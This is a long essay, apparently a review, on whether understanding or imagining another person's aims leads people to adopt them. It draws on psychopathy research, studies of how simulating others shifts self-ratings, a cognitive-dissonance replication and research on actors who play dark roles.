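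An ordinary understanding of loneliness and bank letters is enough for him, and the pooled results suggest that most people with psychopathic traits have that. He and Mrs Hale's honest neighbour both know that she wants her savings to be safe, but only the neighbour wants this for her, so they use that knowledge differently.

This makes psychopathy good evidence that a person can understand someone without caring about them, but weaker evidence about what keeps people from adopting aims they understand. Carl might be indifferent to Mrs Hale's wishes and still take on the aims of a gang leader he admires.

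### Able to empathise, but not inclined to

Perhaps Carl understands people well when he has a reason to and otherwise doesn't bother. At his sister's birthday party he might not notice that she has been crying, though he would have seen it at once if he had come to borrow money. In *Psychopathic individuals have the ability to empathize*, Dolan (2019) reports a study in which people high in psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism appeared able to empathise but were not inclined to.

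*Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous traits, discusses a proposal by Drayton and others that psychopathic people avoid dealing with the emotional consequences of their actions by not considering the victim's mind at all. They can still consider it when it helps them get something.

In 2013, Harma Meffert and others tested this idea with brain scans of 18 people with psychopathy and a control group. The participants watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers first asked them to watch as they would a favourite film, according to TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, and later to try to feel what the person in the film was feeling. The researchers also had them experience the touches themselves, to find out which brain areas responded.

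When people with psychopathy just watched others, they showed less activity than the control group in brain areas that were active when they had the experience themselves. The gap narrowed when they tried to empathise. Meffert and her co-authors called this deliberate response "relatively normal" in their title, but with only 18 people with psychopathy, they could have missed a moderate remaining difference.

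The researchers compared participants' responses to someone else's experience with their responses to their own, and nobody had to answer a question about the person in the film. The result is therefore closer to evidence about affective empathy, although Chang and colleagues treat it as evidence about working out what others feel. It suggests that people with psychopathy share less of the experiences they see unless they try, but it doesn't show how much they understood while they were just watching.

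A larger study makes the effect of instructions less certain. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, 121 prisoners looked at pictures of injuries and imagined the injuries happening to themselves or to somebody else. According to a summary in *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, when prisoners imagined another person, those with higher scores on the interpersonal and affective traits had weaker responses in the insula and in the amygdala, a deep brain structure that helps process emotion. Deliberately imagining someone else's injury therefore did not remove the difference. The two studies used different materials and instructions, so trying to feel a touch in a film may work better than imagining an injury from a picture. The result from 18 people may also have been partly luck.

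Other scans are consistent with a weak spontaneous response but do not test it properly. In *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, 19 offenders with strong psychopathic traits saw happy, angry and disgusted faces and heard laughter and crying. Brain areas involved in movement and touch responded less in the offenders than in healthy men to almost all of these expressions. The researchers did not test whether the responses changed when the offenders tried to empathise. In *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, 11 imprisoned psychopaths showed no overall deficit in recognising emotions and inferring mental states compared with 18 healthy people, but their amygdalas were less active while they inferred mental states. If that difference is reliable, people can reach the same answer about someone's feelings with less of the brain activity that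 usually accompanies such judgements.

### The prisoners who ignored the avatar

In 2018, Drayton and others published the best-known evidence that psychopathic people do not take others' perspectives automatically. They gave 106 prisoners the dot-perspective task, in which people report how many discs they or an avatar can see. The avatar matched each participant's gender and race.

When prisoners reported what the avatar saw, their own different view slowed those with high and low psychopathy scores equally. But when they reported what they saw themselves, the avatar's different view slowed high scorers less than low scorers. The prisoners it slowed least tended to have more assault charges. Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can take another person's view on purpose but lack the usual tendency to do it without trying, and that this may help explain their callousness.

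However, the avatar may have been affecting something other than mindreading. Gardner and Thorn attributed most of the usual slowdown to attention. If so, the high scorers may only have been better at ignoring a distraction. Chang and colleagues point out that psychopathic people have broader difficulties in attending to several streams of information at once. A man who attends only to his own count would ignore an arrow just as he ignores an avatar, so Drayton's result could be real but have nothing to do with mindreading.

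Even if the avatar's view is what normally slows people down, a lack of interference has two possible explanations. The high scorers may never have worked out what the avatar saw, as Drayton and colleagues believe, or they may have worked it out and kept it from affecting their own answer. The sand experiments could not distinguish these possibilities either. In the dot task, keeping the avatar's view separate would look like a lack of empathy, but it is what a person needs to do to model another mind without confusing it with their own.

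The task also requires very little understanding of another mind. A prisoner who can work out that someone facing left can't see a disc on the right might still be unable to guess why his cellmate is angry. The result for deliberate perspective-taking therefore shows only that the high scorers could do the simplest version. The correlation with assault charges doesn't establish a cause either. Narrow attention might make a man both quick at counting discs and slow to notice that an argument is turning into a fight.

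In *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, Jones and Waller (2020) recruited 440 people in the United States through an online marketplace to compare interference from the avatar with interference from the arrow. Each participant saw only one of the two, because participants in earlier studies had often done both versions of the task, and one could have influenced their responses to the other. Jones and Waller predicted that people with more psychopathic traits would show less interference from the avatar but not from the arrow. If the traits reduced both kinds of interference, attention would be the better explanation. Their poster describes the design but gives no results.

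Weinstein, Whitmore and Mills (2022), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Tendencies*, asked whether the usual measures capture meaningful differences between people at all. Their 150 participants from the community did the dot task and filled in a psychopathy questionnaire. The question matters for Drayton's result because a task can reliably slow people down on average without reliably ranking them. If a man shows strong interference on Monday and none on Thursday, his score on either day may be weak evidence about his character.

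### Toddlers who got angry

If psychopathic people have shared little of others' distress since childhood, as Blair's theory suggests, early signs of this should predict psychopathic traits later in life. Chang and colleagues describe two studies that followed children. In one, toddlers who reacted with anger or hostility to someone in distress between 14 and 36 months of age had more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy at age 23. In the other, children's theory of mind at four and a half did not predict callous traits at ten.

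These results support Blair's theory more than most of the laboratory tests do, because they suggest that early emotional reactions matter more than early understanding. But a toddler who gets angry at another child's crying is reacting to it, and may find it so unpleasant that he wants it to stop. That is closer to personal distress than to indifference. Low concern in the same toddlers did not predict antisocial personality disorder at 23.

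### Telling someone to pay attention

If psychopathic people fail to use an ability they have, prompting them might help. Chang and colleagues suggest teaching them to look deliberately at faces and at what is happening around them. They expect this to improve behaviour even if it doesn't make the person's empathy normal. Carl might then notice that his sister has been crying and at least stop making jokes.

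A prompt could help Carl only if he also had a reason to act on what he noticed. He might not want to lose his sister, or he might have learned that cruelty gets him sent back to prison. He was already paying close attention to Mrs Hale, and it made him a better thief. Most people who imagine how someone in trouble feels become at least somewhat concerned for her. But the responses of the prisoners who imagined other people's injuries suggest that, in someone like Carl, vividly imagining another person's fear may lead to no concern at all.

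## How imagining another person changes the self

After imagining how a friend would feel about something, people describe their own feelings about it as slightly more like the friend's. Suppose Priya remembers failing an exam and marks how she felt on an unnumbered line from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". A researcher scores her mark as 40 out of 100. She then imagines how her friend Dan would feel if he failed an exam. Dan shrugs most things off, so her mark for him scores 70. When she rates her own memory again, her mark scores 46. The gap between her ratings for herself and Dan has fallen from 30 points to 24, although she has learned nothing new about him or the exam.

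Meyer, Zhao and Tamir (2019) used this design in most of the eight studies in *Simulating Other People Changes the Self*. On their account, Priya draws on her own memory to work out how Dan would feel, and what she knows about Dan gets mixed into that memory while she has it in mind. Similarly, eyewitnesses who see a car drive through a red light, and are then told that the light was yellow, may later remember a yellow light. The change in Priya is the reverse of the projection that Woo and Mitchell found, in which people assume that others share their attitudes.

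### How far people move

The shifts measured in the studies were much smaller than Priya's. In the first study, 185 people rated how they had felt during 42 events, such as receiving good news. They then imagined a friend they considered similar to themselves in 14 of those situations and "the average American" in another 14. When they rated their own memories again, the average gap between their ratings for themselves and for the friend had fallen from 11.3 points to 9.3, and the gap for the average American had fallen from 22.9 to 22.0.

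Participants rated the remaining 14 memories twice without imagining anybody else in those situations. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice, so the researchers used these memories to see how much ratings change anyway. There was no gap between self and other to measure, but they could check how far the ratings moved in either direction. The ratings moved by 3.0 points on average, compared with 2.9 for memories paired with the average American and 4.0 for those paired with the friend. Thinking about the average American therefore didn't make people's ratings any less stable than usual, though it may have affected which way they moved.

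Other studies compared different targets. One used personality traits and the television news presenter Walter Cronkite. Another used physical traits and the Empire State Building, which participants rated on how "clean" and "symmetrical" it was. In the last study, participants chose two people unlike themselves, one they liked and one they disliked.

| What people rated | Closer target | Fall in the gap | More distant target | Fall in the gap |
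|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings during past events | Similar friend | 2.0 | Average American | 0.9 |
| Personality traits | Similar friend | 1.9 | Walter Cronkite | 1.1 |
| Physical traits | Similar friend | 2.2 | Empire State Building | 0.9 |
| Feelings during past events | Liked person | 1.7 | Disliked person | 0.9 |

People's self-ratings moved about as far towards a building as towards somebody they disliked. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the procedure kept participants thinking about themselves so much that they used themselves as a guide even when judging the Empire State Building. But a building has no mind to simulate, so about a point of the shift may have nothing to do with understanding anyone. For example, people may gradually use the rating line differently. Since they rate the target and then themselves again late in the session, those two ratings would be closer even if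 their view of themselves had not changed. The extra point of shift towards friends is better evidence that imagining a person has an effect.

### Is it only a leftover number?

Priya might also drift towards 70 just because she has recently marked 70, an effect called anchoring. To test this, Meyer and colleagues had 168 people read about a stranger. Participants judged how the stranger would feel about half of the events, and for the other half they clicked on a mark that supposedly showed the stranger's own answer. The experimenters had made up these answers, placing them as far from participants' first ratings as participants' guesses were. The gap fell from 10.5 points to 8.9 when people had made the judgement themselves, but rose from 10.5 to 11.5 when they had copied an answer.

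Copying a number is clearly not enough to produce the effect, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between copying an answer and guessing one. The experimenters placed each made-up answer a set distance above or below the participant's first rating, at random. If her second rating varies randomly, it is as likely to move away from that answer as towards it, and a large move towards it will overshoot. Random variation can therefore only widen the average gap between the second rating and the copied answer. Participants' own guesses did not have this disadvantage.

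*Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2021) provides stronger evidence against the simplest explanations. In one study, people rated themselves on a trait such as "funny", then rated a friend on either a related trait, such as "amusing" or "witty", or an unrelated physical one, such as "clean-shaven". When they rated themselves again, their ratings moved towards the friend's by 1.3 or 1.4 points for related traits, but hardly at all for unrelated ones. If people had only started using the rating line differently, the gap between their ratings of themselves and the friend would probably have changed for unrelated traits too.

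The effect also appeared across languages. Among 172 people fluent in English and Spanish, self-ratings moved about as much when people rated themselves on "beautiful" and a friend on "hermoso" as when they used the same word for both, so they were not just repeating a response to a familiar word. In another study by Meyer and colleagues, 177 people wrote about their memories instead of rating them, and the language in their second accounts was slightly more like their descriptions of other people in similar situations.

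### One day later and two days later

Rubin-McGregor and colleagues tested separate groups immediately, 24 hours and 48 hours after they had imagined other people. The gap between participants and the people they had imagined fell by 1.7 points in the first group, 0.7 in the second and 0.3 in the third. The 48-hour result was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the results for the friend and the average American. They call the changes "durable" in their title, but more than four fifths of the shift was gone after two days.

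Even so, a shift towards Dan's rating after a day is better evidence that imagining him changed how Priya remembers the exam. If she rates herself and Dan on Monday, any temporary habit in how she uses the line should make his rating resemble her own Monday rating, not the one she makes on Tuesday.

Meyer and colleagues also report two studies in which the effect lasted 24 hours. In one, the gap fell from 13.7 points to 13.0. In the other, they describe a fall, but the printed averages rise from 11.6 to 12.3. They may have swapped the two figures.

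Rubin-McGregor and colleagues point out that people think about others constantly, so small shifts might add up. A detective who reads one man's emails every day for two years would be a good test case. But for most people, Dan's influence might fade before they thought about him again, and other friends would change them in other ways. Nobody in these studies imagined the same person repeatedly over weeks.

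### Why a friend might have more influence

Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept* that imagining another person changes how people see themselves only if they draw on self-knowledge to do it. In their four studies, people's views of themselves changed more after they imagined someone similar to them, and the changes spread to related traits. Older adults, who are less likely to draw on self-knowledge when they imagine others, changed less.

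If this is right, Priya's memory of her own exam might mix with what she knows about Dan if she simulates him by recalling how she felt and adjusting for his temperament. It would have no chance to mix if she simply noted that "Dan doesn't mind failing exams", as the metarepresentation account of belief would suggest, without thinking about her own exam. Similarly, a detective who sees a fraudster as nothing like herself should be safer from this effect than one who thinks she might have done the same in his position.

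The evidence for this is indirect, because similar people differ from dissimilar ones in other ways. In Meyer and colleagues' last study, people moved further towards someone they liked than towards someone they disliked, but they also felt much more similar to the person they liked. Older adults also differ from younger ones in ways other than their use of self-knowledge.

Rubin-McGregor and colleagues found no effect of similarity. Their participants moved 1.7 points towards both the friend and the average American. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues suggest that this may be because most participants lived outside the United States and may have felt more similar to the average American than Americans do. But these participants rated their similarity to the average American at only 34 out of 100, compared with 50 in Meyer and colleagues' first study. If similarity drives the effect, the difference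 between the friend and the average American should have been larger than in that study.

In all these studies, participants described themselves by rating how they had felt at some past event or how well a word such as "charming" fitted them. If Dan wanted to drop out of university, none of these ratings would show whether Priya had begun to want that too. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a changed self-image might change behaviour, so that someone who comes to see herself as a voter is more likely to vote, but they leave this to future research.

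### Attitudes that leak and attitudes people choose to keep

Philosophers have described a wider range of effects. Gendler (2006), in *Imaginative contagion*, uses the title phrase for cases where merely imagining something has effects we would expect only from perceiving or believing it. Her examples involve visual images, imagined movements, emotions about fiction and social priming, in which thinking about a kind of person makes someone behave more like that. Blaauw (2006), in *Belief and pretense*, replies that such cases matter for theories of how people form beliefs as well as theories of imagination.

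People can acquire attitudes by imagining them, whether or not they think those attitudes are fitting. Suppose Priya plays a strict vegetarian in a role-playing game. She thinks through the character's reasons, decides they are good and stops eating meat. In *Self-Involving Imagination*, the philosopher Alex Fisher calls this export, which means keeping an imagined attitude because it seems fitting. Now suppose instead that Priya still sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but after months of playing the character she feels slight disgust at a colleague's ham sandwich. Fisher calls this contagion, because she has acquired the attitude without thinking it fits.

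Export can lead to full endorsement, but imagination plays a fairly ordinary part in it, because Priya could have read the same arguments in a book. Contagion is more troubling for anyone who has to imagine aims she rejects, because her judgement that they are wrong may not protect her from it.

A harder case to classify is a smoker who pretends to dislike cigarettes until he really does, an example Fisher takes from David Velleman. Fisher treats this as contagion because the smoker already wanted to lose his craving, so he did not learn from the pretence that losing it would be good. But the smoker welcomes his new attitude, whereas Priya might find her disgust annoying. The example at least concerns a desire and not just a self-description, though it comes from a philosopher and not an experiment.

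In *Infectious Imagination*, Fisher also separates effects by when they appear. Someone may stay nervous as she walks home from a horror film, or she may shake off a character and then find herself thinking like him days later. Fisher attributes the delayed effects to habit. Because habits take long repetition to form, he thinks, these effects are uncommon in general but often reported by actors. Role-players also act on what they imagine, unlike someone who imagines a spider in an armchair, which makes their imagined attitudes more like real ones.

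Some evidence suggests that imagined roles affect conduct. Fisher describes an experiment in which people wrote about a day in a professor's life. Those who took the professor's perspective later rated themselves as smarter and more analytical, and they did better on an analytical task than people who had taken a cheerleader's perspective. In virtual reality, people who had controlled a tall avatar were more confident in a later face-to-face negotiation than people who had controlled a short one. The professor result needs particular caution because psychologists have had trouble replicating a related finding, that thinking about professors makes people better at quizzes. Even if it holds, someone can work through a puzzle more carefully without coming to share any of a professor's aims.

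Research on violent video games comes closer to testing whether people adopt the aims they imagine having. Fisher finds no evidence that players who imagine wanting to murder someone come to want to do it. The links researchers report are with milder behavior, such as yelling or completing a partial word as an aggressive word instead of a neutral one.

Fisher thinks that imagined immoral attitudes rarely, if ever, leak into a person's own, and gives two reasons. People often resist imagining that they hold such attitudes, and when they do imagine it, they may deliberately quarantine those attitudes from their own. A detective cannot rely on resistance, because she has to imagine a criminal's aims to understand him and predict what he will do, even as she rejects those aims.

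### Arguing for a view one rejects

The most thoroughly tested version of this problem is having to argue for something you oppose. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had students give talks defending assigned positions, and the speakers tended to change their opinions more than the listeners did. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task had been enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task more enjoyable than those who received $20 did.

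Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains this result. People feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and changing the attitude is one way to relieve the discomfort. A student paid $20 can tell himself that he lied for the money, but a student paid $1 has a weaker excuse, so he may decide that the task was not so bad.

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They had students write an essay for a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees, and either reminded them that they were free to refuse or simply told them to write. Students who felt free had no excuse for what they wrote, so they were expected to change their minds more. One meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.81 standard deviations in these studies, which is large. But the individual studies were small. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper's 1983 experiment, for example,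 had only ten students in each group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.40.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a version of that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed 3,822 after exclusions. Some students wrote in favour of a policy that most students opposed, usually higher fees, with or without a reminder that they were free to refuse. Others were also free to refuse, but wrote about issues that a future university committee should investigate.

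The reminder made no difference. On a nine-point scale where 1 meant strong disagreement with the policy, students averaged 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it. The standardised difference was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, so even a small effect in the predicted direction is unlikely.

Critics replied that the students without a reminder did not feel forced. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9, compared with 6.5 for those who received the reminder, so they too may have felt responsible for their essays. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, concede that this could matter. But they found that students in the same position had felt even freer in nine earlier studies that researchers had counted as support for the theory. Another critic's reanalysis found that students who felt freer changed their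 opinions more. This could be because students with strong opinions both felt more constrained and were harder to persuade.

Students who argued for the policy still ended up less opposed to it than those who wrote about something else. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says this tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. The support is weak because the essay writers had also spent up to five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees. Some may have thought of a good one, such as their university needing more teachers. That would be export in Fisher's sense, which would not require any discomfort. If discomfort had caused the change, the reminder should probably have made the change larger.

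This experiment is closer to the question of aims than the self-rating studies, because someone who supports higher fees wants them to go up. The students also believed a real committee would read their arguments, so they were doing more than imagining an opponent's view. Yet with averages around 2.6 out of 9, most still clearly opposed the policy they had just defended. They answered straight after writing, when any effect of the essay should have been strongest, and the researchers did not test whether they were still less opposed weeks later.

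## Actors in character and after dark roles

The students who wrote in favour of higher fees argued only once, for a few minutes, for a view they rejected. Adam voices Iago's aims at every performance for months, and his director wants him to be convincing. If voicing another person's aims leads people to adopt them, actors who play murderers and abusers should be among the first to show it.

### Building Iago from the outside or the inside

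Adam could start with how Iago stands, moves and speaks. Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, call such methods "outside-in". Performers in Kabuki, Peking opera and commedia dell'arte train mainly in physical skills, often including fixed codes of gesture, and expect the character's inner life to grow out of them. The eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot wanted actors to leave their own emotions out. According to Gregory Brown (2019), in *Blurred Lines Between Role and Reality*, Diderot's ideal actor observes how people express strong emotions, then tries out tones and gestures until he finds the right combination. The actor can then produce tears without feeling sad.

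Adam could also start with what Iago wants. The Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski taught actors to study a character's history, imagine his circumstances, and decide what he wants in each scene and what stands in his way. Much of this preparation is cognitive empathy with a fictional person. During the performance, Stanislavski wanted actors to stop thinking of the character as "he" and respond as if the events were happening to them. In the American version, known as the Method, actors also recall events from their own lives that made them feel as the character does. Adam might remember losing a part to somebody he thought less talented.

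Gregory Brown notes that Stanislavski also warned actors never to judge their characters' morals, because they would then lose conviction. During the play, an actor who follows this advice gives up some of the resistance that Fisher thinks protects people from immoral attitudes they imagine having, but he can still condemn a character such as Iago afterward.

Most acting schools now combine the two approaches, and an audience may not be able to tell which one an actor is using. Berry (2021), in *The Science of Acting*, points out that every method ends in physical changes that researchers can record and model. A chilling performance is therefore weak evidence of what the actor feels, and even weaker evidence of what he wants.

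### Nerves, applause and jealousy

Even when an actor's feelings match his character's, they may have a different cause. When Elia Kazan directed Tennessee Williams's *Sweet Bird of Youth*, he wanted Paul Newman's character to seem alienated, so he told the rest of the cast to snub Newman during rehearsals. Newman didn't know about the instruction, and the snubs made him feel alienated from his colleagues.

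In the 1990s, the psychologist Elly Konijn sent questionnaires to professional stage actors in the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States. The actors recalled a scene from late in a run and rated how strongly they and their character had each felt various emotions. Konijn found that actors mostly have what she calls task emotions, which come from the job of performing. Fu (2026) reports in *Sing it, interpret it* that task emotions were not significantly correlated with the characters' emotions. While Iago seethes with jealousy, the actor playing him may be excited by a full house and worried that another actor will forget his next line.

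The actors described their feelings from memory, and they had read in the questionnaire that it covered their feelings as performers separately from the character's feelings. Some may have reported a neater division than they experienced. Still, if actors usually felt whatever their characters felt, even their recollections should have shown a clear match.

Fu interviewed five experienced musical theatre singers. Crying makes it hard to sing, so they had a practical reason to keep their own emotions separate from their characters'. One of them, the baritone Jun Yi, began to cry during his dialogue at his last performance in a show. Many fans in the audience were already crying, probably because they thought he was leaving the production. The farewell seems to have caused his tears, though they may have suited the scene.

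There is some evidence that actors are better at understanding other people than at sharing their feelings. *Could Acting Training Improve Social Cognition and Emotional Control?* (McDonald, Goldstein and Kanske, 2020) describes a 2009 study in which adolescent and adult actors scored above average on theory-of-mind tasks but not on empathy. But in a later study, children and adolescents improved on both after a year of acting classes, while those who took other arts classes did not.

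### Answering as Romeo or Juliet

Brown and colleagues carried out the first brain-imaging study of dramatic acting. They recruited 15 young actors, 11 of them women, who had trained in a Stanislavski-based method at the same Canadian university. Before the scans, the actors rehearsed the balcony scene from *Romeo and Juliet* and practised answering questions as their character.

In the scanner, the actors read questions such as "Would you tell your parents if you fell in love?" and silently made up 12-second answers. In one scan they answered as themselves, and in another they described what a close friend would do. In a third, the women answered as Juliet and the men as Romeo, after taking about a minute on average to get into character. In the last, they answered as themselves but imagined speaking with a British accent. Each scan contained nine questions. Afterwards, the actors rated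 how fully they had been in character, averaging 7.5 out of 10.

The actors showed less activity in the ventromedial and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex when they answered in character than when they answered as themselves. Both areas are often active when people think about themselves, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the reduced activity may represent a "loss of self". The precuneus, on the midline towards the back of the brain, was more active when the actors answered in character than in any of the other three conditions.

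The British accent condition makes this reading less convincing. The actors were told to answer as themselves, yet a similar, weaker reduction appeared in the same frontal areas. Brown and colleagues propose that changing one's voice is a first step out of oneself, since a person has only one voice. But someone can put on an accent without losing herself in any worrying sense. The reduction could instead reflect the effort of controlling how one speaks.

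Another possibility is that the actors already knew many of their own answers but had to invent Juliet's. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The comparison with a friend doesn't rule it out either, because each actor chose someone she knew very well. As the researchers suggest, it would help to compare a rehearsed speech by Juliet with an equally rehearsed speech about the actor's own life.

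The activity in the precuneus may even be a sign that the actor kept her sense of self. Acting teachers have long described a split consciousness, in which the actor lives through the scene while also watching where she stands. The precuneus helps direct attention, so Brown and colleagues think the extra activity may reflect this split. McDonald and colleagues summarise this as the actor maintaining her identity as a conscious self while taking on the character's perspective. But the precuneus also supports mental imagery and memory, so it might have been active because she was picturing the balcony.

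All of these interpretations rest on data from 15 people and a lenient first statistical threshold, which makes false positives more likely. The experiment also provides little evidence about endorsement, because the researchers did not check whether the actors' own views had changed. They could have asked the actors to answer the same questions, as themselves, before and after the scan, much as Meyer and colleagues asked people to rate their own memories twice.

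### Failing to notice one's own name

An actor in a scanner has to lie still, so a later team used wearable sensors that measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain with infrared light. Greaves (2026), in *Theatre-Neuroscience*, describes how pairs of actors wore them while rehearsing *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. They occasionally heard their own name or the other actor's. Two areas of the left frontal lobe responded less to the actor's own name during acting than during control tasks, such as reading a Shakespearean prologue out of character.

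Greaves takes this as further support for the idea that actors suppress the self in character. But an actor who is moving around, remembering lines and watching a partner has less attention to spare than one who is reading aloud. A surgeon might also respond weakly to her name while operating, without having become anyone else. Actors also have a reason to ignore their own names, because answering to them would disrupt the scene.

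A better control would be a physically and mentally demanding task that doesn't involve playing a character, such as learning a complicated dance with a partner. Another team is now repeating the Romeo and Juliet study and aims to use the results in drama therapy.

### Do actors come to resemble their characters?

Neither imaging study involved a villain or tracked the actors afterward. The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from research that tested actors before and after they worked on a role.

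Hannah (1994), in *Acting and Personality-Change*, had 14 student actors in one production describe themselves using a standard list of adjectives before rehearsals, midway through rehearsals, during the run and a month after it ended. The researchers compared these self-descriptions with a profile of each actor's character. The actors' self-descriptions moved towards their characters during rehearsals and performances. The researchers had expected directors to cast people who already resembled their characters, but found no support for this.

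This fits the laboratory finding that people's self-ratings drift towards a friend they have just imagined, and it covers months of real work on a part. But the study compared actors with their characters and had no comparison group of students who spent the same weeks on something else. An actor rehearsing every night may describe herself as tense because she is short of sleep, which would make her look more like any tense character. A shift during the run also doesn't show that any of the change remained a month later.

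The study also provides little evidence about dark roles, since 14 people in one play are unlikely to include more than a few villains. An actor playing Iago might also start to call himself "cynical" without wishing to ruin anyone.

Other researchers have looked for dissociation, a break in the usual connections between a person's thoughts, feelings, memories and sense of identity. It ranges from ordinary daydreaming to psychiatric disorder. In *Rating the Acting Moment* (Panero, 2018), 44 acting students and 43 other students performed the same monologue. The acting students reported more dissociation afterwards than before, while the others showed no significant rise.

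Dissociation did not predict how highly raters scored the performances, though; only acting experience did. An actor apparently doesn't need to feel especially detached from herself to perform well, at least in a single monologue.

Panero also describes an earlier study in which six months of training did not increase dissociation in conservatory students. The students started with unusually high scores, mainly because they were easily absorbed in what they imagined. Two studies by Paula Thomson and Victoria Jaque found that actors also scored higher on the kinds of dissociation that clinicians worry about, so the evidence is mixed on whether the high scores are harmless. Either way, if acting increased dissociation, an effect would probably have appeared within six months of daily acting.

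### Surveys of actors' distress

Much larger surveys show that many actors are unhappy, but they provide less evidence of why. Burgoyne, Poulin and Rearden (1999) studied how acting affects students and wrote about "boundary blurring" between actor and character, which they discussed alongside both personal growth and distress. *In the Wings* (Arias, 2019) cites their work among studies linking acting to poor mental health.

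In the Australian Actors' Wellbeing Study, 39% of the 782 actors who responded had trouble relaxing or letting go after an "emotionally and physically demanding" role, according to the Australian performers' union, MEAA (2015). The actors also reported more depression, anxiety and stress than Australian adults overall. According to the University of Sydney's *Demands of acting hurting mental health* (2015), over 40% drank to let go after a demanding performance.

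The question covered both physically and emotionally demanding roles, so an actor who can't sleep after three hours of sword fighting or after playing a grieving mother would say yes. The survey therefore doesn't show how many actors have trouble letting go of villains.

The respondents may also have been unrepresentative. ArtsHub's *Keeping theatre makers safe* puts the number of actors working in Australia at about 8,000, so roughly one in ten took part. Distressed actors may have been more willing to answer a survey about wellbeing.

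Actors have other reasons to be distressed. In the same survey, 41% earned less than $10,000 a year from acting, and more than a fifth had a total income well below the poverty line. About a quarter had been bullied or harassed at work.

A newer British survey gives another reason not to blame the roles. Advanced Television's *Mental health challenges plague UK acting community* (2026) reports that the charity Actors' Trust polled 3,700 actors and stage management professionals. About three quarters of this combined group had experienced mental health difficulties in the past three years, according to Theatre Weekly, compared with a national average of 20%. The group includes stage managers, who don't play characters but work the same late hours as actors on similarly insecure contracts.

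### Being upset by a character and agreeing with him

Some of the distress does come from the roles themselves. The University of Adelaide's *Actors highly vulnerable to mental health problems* describes actors who had nightmares and intrusive thoughts related to their roles. An actress who plays a poisoner might have nightmares every night about the victim's face. The role has clearly affected her, but the nightmares suggest that she finds poisoning horrible. If she shared the poisoner's aims, she would have less reason to wake up frightened.

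A worker can be exhausted or still keyed up after work without losing her sense of who she is. In *Persona-mediated dissociation*, a theoretical paper about sex workers, Sather (2026) distinguishes a deliberate, reversible work persona from a loss of identity. Sather expects distress mainly when people use the persona for too long, have trouble leaving it, or lack the time and support to unwind.

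Sather also discusses research on emotional labour, managing one's feelings to suit a job. In a meta-analysis, workers who faked feelings were more likely to be depressed or anxious and to sleep badly. Those who tried to feel the emotions they had to show had no consistent increase in mental health problems.

If getting inside a feeling were the main danger, one would expect the opposite. The comparison with theatre is loose, though, because a waiter who fakes a smile is hiding his irritation from a customer who may believe him, whereas everybody watching Adam knows he is acting.

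### A polite student and a murderer's part

The few reports of actors behaving like the villains they play come from interviews. For *Out of character*, Taylor (2017) interviewed teachers at Australia's leading drama schools. One described a gentle, polite student who became rude and aggressive while playing one of the men in a re-enactment of the 1986 murder of Anita Cobby in Sydney. The teacher had to tell him that there seemed to be "seepage" between him and the character.

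The student's rudeness is better evidence of carry-over than a nightmare, because he was behaving differently outside the play, apparently without noticing. But being rude is very different from wanting to hurt somebody. He may have been keeping up the voice and posture he practised all day, or the material may have frightened him and made him short-tempered. His teacher's account does not show that he came to think more highly of the murderer, or that he stayed rude after the production closed.

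Gregory Brown interviewed six members of the American Screen Actors Guild, who said that roles had often affected their emotions and behaviour in daily life, and occasionally their romantic relationships. Some became romantically involved with fellow actors and later thought they had fallen for the character. But Brown wanted to understand actors who had already noticed this kind of influence, and he found some of them through an acting coach with whom he had discussed immersive acting. The interviews are therefore useful for learning what carry-over feels like, but not for estimating how common it is.

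In *The Effect of Acting Upon the Human Mind* (Sammut, 2013), four experienced Maltese actors all described roles that had left temporary effects, but none seemed likely to become confused about their identity. A sample of four could easily miss something rare, but the stronger studies would also lead one to expect short-lived effects with no lasting confusion.

### The record on Heath Ledger

The most famous supposed victim of a dark role is Heath Ledger, who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and died in January 2008, before the film came out. Sammut writes, without offering evidence, that Ledger's difficulty in switching from work to reality contributed to his death. Tinkler (2014), in *Research project looks at how de-roling may help actors shed intense roles*, quotes a student researcher who says that Ledger could not separate the character from himself, but also offers no evidence.

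New York City's medical examiner concluded that Ledger died accidentally from the combined effects of prescription drugs, including painkillers and sedatives. By then he had finished playing the Joker and was working on another film. According to Gregory Brown's second-hand account, Ledger had told a *New York Times* journalist that he was sleeping about two hours a night and that sleeping pills weren't helping.

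A demanding part may have made Ledger's insomnia worse, and insomnia may have been one reason he took some of the drugs. Even if both are true, that is no reason to think he came to share the Joker's enthusiasm for murder.

Other press stories mix up different effects. Brie Larson prepared for eight months to play a kidnapped woman in the film *Room*, and practiced imagining that her wrist was sore until she felt the pain without trying. She has also said that she sometimes finds it hard to remember what belonged to a role and what didn't. Larson describes carry-over from her roles, but in *Room* she played the kidnapper's victim, so her account isn't evidence about adopting a villain's values.

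### Playing Voldemort for five minutes

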